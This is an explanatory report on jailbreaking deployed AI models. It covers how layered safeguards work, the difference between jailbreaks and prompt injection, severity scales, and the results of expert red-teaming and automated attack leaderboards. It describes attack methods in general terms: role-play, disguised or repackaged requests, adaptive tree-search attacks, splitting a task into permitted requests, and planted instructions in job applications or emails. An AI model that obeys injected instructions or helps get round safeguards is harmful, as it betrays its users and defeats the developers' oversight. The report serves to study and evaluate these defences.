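# Jailbreaking deployed AI models: why prompts still get past safeguards, and what the public knows about it

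## What a jailbreak is and what it has to get past

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that the model does something its developer meant to prevent. A prompt is whatever the user gives the model, usually text but sometimes an image or a file. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop the model from giving harmful help, whether inside the model or in the software around it. Someone can jailbreak a chatbot by typing a message that gets an answer a plain request would not have produced. They do not need to break into a computer or alter the model.

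Developers do not expect to eliminate jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its Claude models, that it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to them.

### How a model learns to refuse

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing. At that stage it has no particular habit of refusing. It continues a request for a guide to picking locks as it would any other text, and a plausible continuation is the guide.

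A second round of training turns this predictor into an assistant. The developer gives the model examples of instructions with good answers, then has people or other AI systems score the answers it produces, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) to make high-scoring answers more likely. Refusal training is part of this round, and it gives high scores to answers that decline harmful requests. The scoring also has to penalise excessive caution. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), for example, describes how the company worked with a crisis-support organisation so that the model would respond with care in conversations about self-harm instead of refusing to engage.

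Training of this kind gives a model a strong tendency to refuse, but it doesn't create a rule that the software enforces. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no built-in division between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. The developer's rules, the user's request and the user's attempt to get around the rules all arrive as text, and all of them affect the same prediction. A jailbreak is text that shifts the prediction towards answering.

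### From role-play prompts to layered safeguards

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public at the end of November 2022, and within weeks users were sharing prompts that got around its refusals. Many of the early prompts relied on role-play, in which the user asked the chatbot to speak as a character without the usual scruples and then asked that character the forbidden question. The Bloomberg reporter Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, described a case in which ChatGPT declined to explain lock-picking when asked directly but explained it when in character. She profiled Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student who had set up a website early in 2023 where visitors could post such prompts and vote on how well they worked. The hobbyists borrowed the term "jailbreak" from owners of iPhones and similar devices, who jailbreak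 them to install apps that the manufacturer does not allow.

The main obstacle in those months was refusal training, backed by the threat of a ban. OpenAI told Metz that it welcomed people testing the limits of its models but would warn, suspend or ban those who kept prompting for prohibited material. Its newly released GPT-4 had stronger restrictions, and the role-play prompt that had worked on the older model now worked only occasionally. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, predicted "sort of a race" in which developers would block some jailbreaks and users would find others.

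Developers have since put more of their effort outside the model. In May 2025 Anthropic argued in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* that its protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse met a standard it had written for itself. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said it used a set of mechanisms that were each imperfect but together made the model very difficult to misuse. Security engineers call this defence in depth: an attacker has to get past every layer, so no single layer has to be perfect. Academic researchers have focused more on the model itself. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that retraining the model was among the most common defences in the literature, and that defences of all kinds were fewer and less varied than attacks.

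### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a well-protected chatbot for ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Anthropic has published enough about its products to show how they would handle this request.

The product places the user's request after a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which may cover the product's purpose, the tone to take and the subjects to avoid. The system prompt is a soft barrier because the model receives it and the user's words in one stream of text, with markers to show who wrote which part. The programmer Willison (2026) summarised research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell which found that models do not reliably distinguish the developer's privileged text from the user's.

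Classifiers, which are separate AI systems usually smaller than the main model, also read the conversation to find and block harmful prompts or answers. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models with special instructions or extra training, and can run several at once, each looking for one type of harm. A classifier that detects a request for malware can trigger extra instructions in the system prompt to steer the answer, and in a narrow set of cases the system stops the model from responding. With Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user of the block and passes the request to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

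Deciding how readily the classifier should block requests takes judgement, especially in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use many of the same skills. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Ransomware falls under prohibited use. Writing code that exploits a software flaw counts as high-risk dual use, since professional testers do it too. Anthropic aims to block both categories. It classes searching for flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk, but still blocks a large fraction of these requests. Debugging and routine repairs are benign, but the classifiers sometimes block them too.

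The company calls this deliberate over-blocking a "safety margin". It causes false positives, where a safeguard blocks harmless requests, but it also means that a prompt that barely gets past the classifier will probably obtain only something harmless from within the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

If no classifier stops the request for ransomware, the model has to respond, and its refusal training will normally make it decline a plain request. If the user finds a wording that overcomes the refusal, the model starts to write, but the classifiers can still block its answer. Checking the answer as well as the request makes sense because a user can disguise a request, while the answer usually has to contain the harmful material to be useful.

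The last layer operates after the exchange. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives Claude a short extra instruction after each of its replies. Claude then records whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review it. Other tools work on whole accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries together, which can expose misuse that no single exchange would reveal, such as an automated influence campaign.

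Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits jailbreaking unless the company has authorised it. This exception allows for red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses. The company may warn users it suspects of violating the policy, slow or limit their access, or close their accounts.

Some business customers use Claude on terms under which Anthropic does not keep their conversations, so it has no stored conversations from them to review after the fact. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reported on a tool for these customers that looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. The tool was released for public testing in November 2026.

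### Where layers are missing

Most of these layers run on the developer's computers and are not included with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Xu and colleagues sort defences by where they act: on the incoming prompt, in the system prompt, in the model's parameters through further training, while the model writes the answer, or on the finished answer. Only the further training is stored in the parameters, so it is the only one of these defences that comes with the download. Someone who runs the downloaded model can write the system prompt or leave it empty, can leave out classifiers, and has no account for a company to review.

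Someone who has downloaded a model can also retrain it until it stops refusing. This goes beyond jailbreaking in the usual sense because it changes the model and not just the prompt, and Xu and colleagues exclude it from the attacks they study. For an open-weight model, resistance to jailbreaks therefore protects only against people who do not retrain it.

Safeguards also vary among models that stay on a company's servers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic, but the company released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards and only to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. For those users, restricted access replaces some of the protection that classifiers provide for the public. Other differences reflect how much protection each developer has chosen to build. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research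 organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and broke two of them for under $300 each, but did not break the other two.

A company can also build a safeguard layer without applying it to all use of its models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported Anthropic's disclosure that for 11 months its bioweapons classifiers had not covered those chats. A statement that a model "has" a safeguard is therefore incomplete without saying which users and routes to the model it covers.

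### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Jailbreaking is often confused with prompt injection in news reports and even in security products. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in the most worrying form of prompt injection a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the model will read.

David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the applicant for interview. The recruiter asked for nothing improper and may never see the text, but the model may act on it. Such instructions can do more harm when the model can take actions. In *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts, Willison (2025) imagines an assistant that reads and sends its owner's email, and a stranger who emails it an instruction to find and forward the latest sales figures.

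A defence against one of these attacks may do nothing against the other. A filter trained on jailbreaks checks for dangerous subjects and familiar tricks of persuasion. A request to forward some sales figures contains neither, and it is an attack only because someone other than the mailbox's owner wrote it.

Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, defines it as an attack that works by joining untrusted text to a developer's trusted text. By that definition, a user who overrides a chatbot's system prompt is also performing prompt injection, and if the system prompt contains the safety rules, the same act may be a jailbreak. Both attacks also exploit the lack of a firm boundary between instructions and other text.

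### What counts as a jailbreak, and how serious it is

Xu and colleagues give a formal definition. Let *M* be a model with safety training and *P* a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation *T* to the request, which yields the jailbreak prompt *T*(*P*), and the model returns the answer *M*(*T*(*P*)). The jailbreak succeeds if

Judge(*M*(*T*(*P*)), *P*) = true,

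where the judge, a person or a program, decides whether the answer fulfils the harmful intent of the original request. The judge compares the answer with *P* because the transformed prompt may look nothing like it. An answer that begins obligingly and then offers nothing to the purpose does not count.

Researchers usually summarise many such verdicts as an attack success rate. Some studies count the share of harmful requests that an attack eventually unlocks and others the share of individual attempts that succeed, so two rates may not be comparable. *M* can also stand for either the bare model or the finished product. A prompt that defeats the model's refusal training may still fail against the product, where a classifier blocks the answer.

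In both the formal definition and everyday usage, a jailbreak gets past a restriction, however much or little harm is at stake. In 2023 Albert used jailbreaks to get directions for building weapons, and also to get what he considered a better imitation of Ernest Hemingway. Riedl told Metz that he had used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. In a March 2024 post, Willison thought the most common risk was an embarrassing screenshot, and he had not yet heard of a jailbreak enabling a real crime that would otherwise have been out of reach. That assessment is now dated, because Anthropic reported in late 2025, as Zhang and colleagues recount, that suspected state-sponsored attackers had used its coding tool in attempts to break into roughly thirty organisations.

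Jailbreaks vary in how much harm they can do. A rude joke may embarrass the company that made the chatbot. A leaked system prompt may reveal a business's private instructions, though Anthropic publishes its own and does not try to prevent their disclosure. Usable help with a weapon could lead to deaths. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4 for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it.

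If a jailbreak gives the attacker nothing beyond what existing tools offer, its severity is zero and the scoring stops. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would rate as serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

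Breadth, the second item on the scale, separates narrow jailbreaks from universal ones. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Universal jailbreaks are more dangerous because causing serious harm usually takes many steps, and an attacker with a narrow technique may have to find a new one at each step. Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors" but gives no numerical threshold. Testers set their own, so a report that a model has or lacks a universal jailbreak means little unless the reader knows the threshold.

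The distinction mattered in practice in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department restricted access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Its exact severity was still in dispute two weeks later, when CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, published its account.

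## What expert testers find when they attack released models

One of the largest public records of skilled attacks on AI models comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government established in 2023. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of research on more than 30 leading systems and concentrates on language models released between 2022 and October 2025, including some open-weight ones.

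The institute's staff test safeguards by posing as attackers and trying to extract answers that the developer's policy forbids. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests to the same model. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The term "a range" does not specify a number, and the institute's charts use slightly different thresholds. In one chart, an attack counted if it made the model comply with harmful requests at a high rate. In another, the answers also had to be about as accurate as an unprotected model's.

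### From ten minutes to seven hours

Some systems took much more work to break than others. The institute's experts attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, to get help with biological misuse. The older system took about 10 minutes to break, because a publicly known weakness still worked on it. The newer one took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and the expert had to develop a new universal jailbreak.

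UK AISI links this progress to extra layers of protection at several companies, including new forms of safety training and real-time monitoring, and to more work on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

The fortyfold figure comes from one pair of systems, which the institute does not name, in one of the most heavily defended domains, so it should not be read as a general rate of improvement. It also measures the time needed to find a jailbreak, not the time needed to use one. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack, but once someone has published a technique, others can copy it quickly, as happened in the 10-minute test. A model that takes experts seven hours to jailbreak may therefore be well protected until the technique leaks. After that, its protection depends on how fast the developer repairs the weakness.

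Progress was also uneven. Even among very recent releases, experts could break some systems with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took them many hours. They often found a model's biology safeguards much harder to get past than its safeguards on other subjects. One reason is that a company may build a monitor for only one kind of harm. Some systems answered certain malicious requests in a defended category without any jailbreak. Experts got past the safeguards on open-weight models very quickly, in about the same time as those on the less well-defended commercial systems.

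More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a standard test of ability, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in attack success (R² = 0.097). The institute concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money the company puts into them.

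### The tests of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic put a great deal of effort into the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical report released with the models in June, gives an unusually itemised account of attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards. The institute's fortyfold comparison was about biology, so the Fable 5 results do not extend it.

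In the card, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once. This is a stricter threshold than the institute's "range of malicious requests". Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

Anthropic gave testers a set of offensive tasks, such as developing ransomware or compromising a target system. It chose tasks that two of its older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, could usually complete, so if a tester failed, the reason was probably the safeguards and not a lack of skill in the model. Many of the outside testers attacked a stand-in for Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, which had very similar safeguards.

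| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions; later, parts of longer tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 stand-in | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly the stand-in | About five days on each of two approaches | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
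| 10a Labs | Mostly the stand-in | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Mostly the stand-in | Not given | No task completed; inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No compliance with harmful single requests |

The institute got furthest against Fable 5 itself. Within a few hours, its staff had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days, they extended it to longer tasks in which the model uses software tools, and the model sometimes carried out several malicious steps. They could not reliably get it to complete an entire long task and were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 launched. They warned against using these times to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing window was short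 and they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of task.

This was not a universal jailbreak by Anthropic's definition, since it did not unblock most cyber tasks from start to finish. It comes closer to the looser definition in the institute's trends report, because the technique worked on questions in more than one area of hacking. The institute did not call it universal in the findings it shared with Anthropic.

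The unnamed partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, with and without jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of them. This result is compatible with the institute's because the partner used jailbreaks that were already public, whereas the institute's experts developed their own. A model can block every known jailbreak in a test and still fail within hours against a specialist who writes a new one.

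Anthropic describes limitations of the bug bounties, in which it and the security company Gray Swan paid people for successful jailbreaks. Participants could not connect their own programs directly to the model, so they could not run highly automated attacks. They also could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. The two narrow jailbreaks they found were both on simpler tasks with legitimate uses, and each needed its own rewording or supporting software.

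Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could backtrack after a block and run the target model for up to 400 turns on each task. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks. With their ordinary safeguards, Opus 4.8 completed 57% and Opus 4.7 completed 73%. Anthropic doubts that Fable 5's 5% result points to a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

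Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying to apply an automated attack. According to a February 2026 report by the institute, the attack had beaten the strongest classifiers then in use. Trajectory Labs obtained some individual answers and made limited progress on longer tasks, but did not find a universal jailbreak.

Three days after the launch, when the US government restricted access to the model, Anthropic summarised the testing in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said that the US government, the institute, private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. It added that someone would probably find one eventually.

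The statement gives no breakdown of those hours by tester. The largest human effort quantified in the system card is the public bounty, at about 1,000 hours, and its participants attacked the stand-in. Anthropic considers the two sets of defences similar but not identical, because one component must be trained separately for each model.

### Later models and a moving line

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 with a new round of tests. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours testing it and sent more than 6,500 requests. The testers reported 11 possible breaks, but they found no universal jailbreak and did not get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

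Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one of the 11 sessions counted as permitted repair work. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. Four of those ten sessions ended with a working exploit, but a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without help from Fable 5.1.

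Whether those four sessions count as failures of the safeguards depends on what the safeguards are meant to prevent. The attacker got an exploit, and Fable 5.1 contributed material. But if Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the attacker gained little from using Fable 5.1, and the jailbreak would score low on the company's severity scale. Anthropic was judging its own product, so a sceptical reader would want an outside tester to repeat the tasks with the weaker model alone.

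Two other testers had less success. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 questions, half harmful and half dual-use, and got useful information on two, both dual-use. The card's section on robustness includes no result from the UK institute.

The June and September results are hard to compare because Anthropic had changed its rules. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5's classifiers often blocked, so some answers that would have counted as a breach in June were permitted in September. Anthropic also summarised the results differently. In June it reported that no one had found a universal jailbreak. In September its main conclusion was that it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which it describes as universal, easy to discover and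 easy to turn into an attack on a highly capable model. The September claim is weaker, because a universal jailbreak that is hard to discover might not count as critical.

On November 9, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another upgrade to the model. A test of Fable 5 or 5.1 cannot by itself establish how well Fable 5.2 would resist jailbreaks.

OpenAI reported that in its own tests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count requests rather than reusable techniques, so they do not show whether the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse came from many narrow jailbreaks or from one that worked widely.

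OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that used a fixed set of jailbreaks and tests that ran over several turns of conversation. OpenAI also retried attacks from earlier rounds of testing and ran new automated attacks. Retrying old attacks shows whether earlier repairs still work, but new attacks are needed to find new weaknesses.

The institute has tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse since May 2025, beginning with ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes this as an ongoing collaboration rather than a test for one launch. This avoids a problem with the Fable 5 results, which the institute had to report while its attack was still improving.

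A more recent outside test found a weakness that the finished product would have hidden. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation received several versions of OpenAI's model on October 26, about three weeks before its release. In one version, OpenAI had switched off the biological classifiers but kept the model's own refusal training. An early form of that version rarely refused SecureBio's test requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of those requests.

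The versions with full safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so someone testing only the finished product would have seen a perfect score and missed the failure of an inner layer. That failure would have mattered as soon as an attacker got past the classifiers. SecureBio's result covers only requests on one benchmark and does not show how the finished product would respond to a determined jailbreaker.

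### How far the results can be trusted

Expert testers often have access that ordinary attackers lack. They may receive a model before its release, a list of tasks the developer wants to block, or, like SecureBio, a version with some safeguard layers removed. Because they have permission, they have less reason to fear losing their accounts. UK AISI notes that the versions it tests sometimes have different safeguards from the public ones. A jailbreak that works in such a test may fail against the public version, and the reverse is also possible.

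Attackers have their own advantages, since they have no launch date to meet, can share what they find, and can use other models for the parts of a task that a well-defended model refuses. Some tests of Fable 5 gave testers less freedom than a paying customer would have, because bounty participants could not automate their attacks.

What the public learns also depends on what testers and developers choose to publish. The UK institute withholds the names of models and companies in its trends report, so readers cannot look up how a particular chatbot performed. Developers decide which outside results go into their system cards. Anthropic reproduced the institute's findings on Fable 5 at length, including the successful attacks, but summarised most of the other testers' work in its own words. SecureBio published its own account two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so readers can check the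 developer's version against it.

Other developers disclose less about who did the testing. In its passage on outside assessment, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) identifies the testers only as "third-party evaluators", who received an early version and tested which requests it would refuse. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Google for not naming the outside testers of Gemini 3, a predecessor of its current Gemini 4. He argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release. If a developer doesn't disclose who tested a model or for how long, readers cannot tell whether specialists attacked it at length or someone spent a few hours trying old prompts.

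Even a long and fully documented search cannot show that no jailbreak exists. A simple calculation gives a sense of how much a run of failures can rule out. Suppose that every attempt has the same small chance *p* of success, independent of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The private bounty on Fable 5 received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. If each submission had a 0.15% chance of success, or about one in 670, all 2,000 would still fail about 5% of the time. By the usual statistical standard, the result therefore cannot rule out a success rate just below 0.15%. At a rate of 0.15%, another 2,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one jailbreak.

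Real attempts are not independent, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Thousands of people repeating familiar tricks may add almost nothing to what the first hundred found. A skilled team learns from each blocked attempt, so its chance of success can rise as it works. The institute's test of Fable 5 followed that pattern. Testers got single answers after a few hours and parts of longer tasks about two days later.

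Failed searches are better evidence of how long a universal jailbreak takes to find than of whether one exists. If capable people spend several days on a model without finding one, it would probably take most people with similar skill, tools and access at least that long. Anthropic made this kind of claim when it predicted that its classifiers would hold for several days, and further testing could prove it wrong. The claim that a model has no universal jailbreak is much harder to support, because the next search could still find one, however many have failed.

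## Automated comparisons between models and what their numbers mean

Expert testers adapt their methods to each model and stop when time runs out, so their results rarely allow a fair comparison between companies. Automated comparisons involve less skill but are more uniform. A program sends the same attacks and harmful requests to several models, other programs judge the answers, and each model gets a score. FAR.AI published one such comparison, the AI Security Leaderboard, in July 2026 and expressed the scores in dollars.

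### Four models and 1,500 attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the leaderboard's technical report, describes attacks built from 67 simple techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some wrap the request in a story or a document, some disguise its wording, and some add a scripted follow-up message asking for more detail. The techniques can combine in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested a sample of 1,000 combinations drawn at random by a program and another 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer.

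The harmful requests covered five domains, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half openly stated a harmful purpose, and the other half were technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use.

To save money, the team tested in three stages. They first tried each attack on eight requests in a domain. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 new requests. If it worked on at least half of those too, they tried it on all 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. An answer counted as a success only if an AI judge found that it complied, addressed the attacker's actual goal, and contained at least half of the harmful details on a checklist for that request.

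| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000, if one exists |

The expert red-teamer had not tuned the 500 attacks to any particular model, yet 77% of them were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. The red-teamer's choices worked best where random combinations already worked, so the red-teamer was mostly exploiting known weak points more efficiently.

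FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 drew harmful information from every domain tested, but the technical report does not support that. The report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and it records no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

Biology was less well protected in the older Grok 4.3, for which the expert-built attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks. They included none for Grok 4.5, although the newer model did no better in the other four domains. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, suggested two reasons for biology's stronger protection in an interview summarised in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. He said that companies worked on biology first because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that the line between dangerous and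 legitimate questions is clearer there than in chemistry.

The judge's errors make the biology result less certain. FAR.AI staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the judge had counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, including a third of those in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The errors cannot have been spread that evenly, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached the threshold, but some strong biology attacks may have been wrongly scored below it.

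Jailbreaks missed by the judge are less of a concern for the two strongest developers' models. The hand-labelled sample included 200 answers from the older Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review the labellers found no successful jailbreak among them.

### How to put a price on a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues calculated prices in two ways. The $58 and $278 figures are the money spent attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For Grok 4.5, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each implies a total of roughly $3,700.

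An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and many of the 63 may be variations on one idea. The second method therefore models an attacker who goes through the combinations in random order. The attacker tries each one on eight requests and discards it if it works on fewer than half. Any survivor then has to reach 75% on a total of 103 requests, and the attacker stops at the first one that does. The expected price is approximately

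cost per request × requests per attack × attacks tried × redundancy.

Early screening keeps the second factor small. If one attack in ten passes it, the attacker sends an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests per attack instead of 103. The redundancy factor is 1 when the working attacks are all different and rises as they become more alike.

This method puts the price of breaking Grok 4.5 between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581. Without the early screening, the ranges rise to $719–$954 for Grok and about $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. The method also changes which domain looks weakest. Simple division makes cyberattacks the cheapest domain for breaking Grok, at $24, but the modelled attacker pays more in that domain than in any other where Grok broke.

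The models ranked in the same order under every setting the team tried. The prices are therefore useful for ranking models, but they are a poor guide to what a real criminal would pay, because they cover only the fees for using the models and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

The figure of more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a different calculation, because there were no jailbreaks to divide by. As with the failed submissions to the Fable 5 bounty, a run of failures only sets an upper limit on how common working attacks are. After 1,000 failures, that limit is about 0.3% with 95% confidence, so an attacker should expect to test at least 333 combinations before finding one that works. The minimum price is the cost of testing that many.

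The report gives the same minimum, $14,200, for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. That figure reflects how far FAR.AI searched, so it does not show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally resistant, or that either would break at $15,000.

The minimum also applies only to the kinds of attack tested. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker reads each refusal, changes the prompt and tries again, because running them across so many requests would have cost too much. These attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. The UK institute's experts, who do adapt their attacks, got partial results from Fable 5 within hours. According to the interview with Gleave, a determined expert needs weeks to break the strongest models.

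### Why Fable 5 passed one test and failed another

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Franco (2026) used adaptive attacks to test Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to cyberattacks. He reached a much gloomier conclusion, that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

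The attacker was an open-weight model with its refusals removed. In the strongest attack, a tree search, it wrote several versions of a prompt, kept the ones that drew the most promising answers and revised them. In a second attack, it reworded the request once, using persuasion techniques, without seeing how the target responded. Five AI judges from different companies reviewed each apparent success, and at least four had to agree that the answer was harmful.

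| Share of requests unlocked | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One-time persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both attacks combined | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, while Franco obtained 426 harmful answers from it with these two attacks. Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. FAR.AI tested whether one fixed technique would work on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, while Franco's attacker could write a new prompt for every request. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 requests and gets harmful answers to 27 of them, each with a different prompt. The attacker would have a 2.7% success rate under Franco's method but no universal jailbreak under FAR.AI's.

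For example, FAR.AI also tested Opus 4.8 and found no universal jailbreak, but tree search got the model to comply with 11.4% of Franco's cybersecurity requests. That is a substantial weakness, but far below 75%.

The attacks differed too. FAR.AI's were fixed in advance, and Franco's fixed attacks also almost never worked. He sent Fable 5 nearly 47,000 prompts that used a set formula to disguise or repackage a request, and 17 worked. His adaptive attacks usually succeeded within the first one or two revisions, so a little feedback from the target made a large difference.

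The studies also covered different subjects. FAR.AI tested weapons and cyberattacks, where developers have focused most of their safeguard work. Franco's two main attacks succeeded on only 0.28% of cybersecurity requests to Fable 5, but on 21.7% of misinformation requests. Much of the weakness he measured was in areas the leaderboard did not cover.

"Reliably breakable" is therefore easy to misread. Averaged across subjects, a particular harmful request would have failed more than nine times in ten against any of the three models. But if one person sent thousands of requests, or a model had millions of users, a steady number of harmful requests would get through. The study supports this second sense of "reliably breakable", which is the one Franco defends.

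The three models also responded at different rates, with Opus 4.8 giving some response to 91% of the attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76% and Fable 5 to only 56%. Among attempts that drew a response, tree search succeeded at fairly similar rates of 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. Franco infers that much of Fable 5's advantage against tree search came from not responding. This makes little difference to an attacker, since a blank response is as useless as a refusal. It matters more to ordinary users if the model also leaves their harmless questions blank, but the study did not measure whether it does.

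Fable 5.1's poor result against persuasion is harder to explain. Anthropic had loosened its cybersecurity rules for that model, but the success rate on cybersecurity requests stayed close to 1%. The increase came mainly from other subjects, and the rate reached 45.6% for psychological manipulation. Franco had also switched to a newer attacking model for the Fable 5.1 tests, which may account for part of the increase. He considers the increase well supported, but not its size, and he has not rerun Fable 5 with the newer attacker.

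### Single messages and longer conversations

*Proprietary problems*, by Cisco's security team, compares how often attacks on 15 models succeed when the attacker can send one message or several. Attacks limited to one message succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could send several messages, the range was 7.89% to 88.30%.

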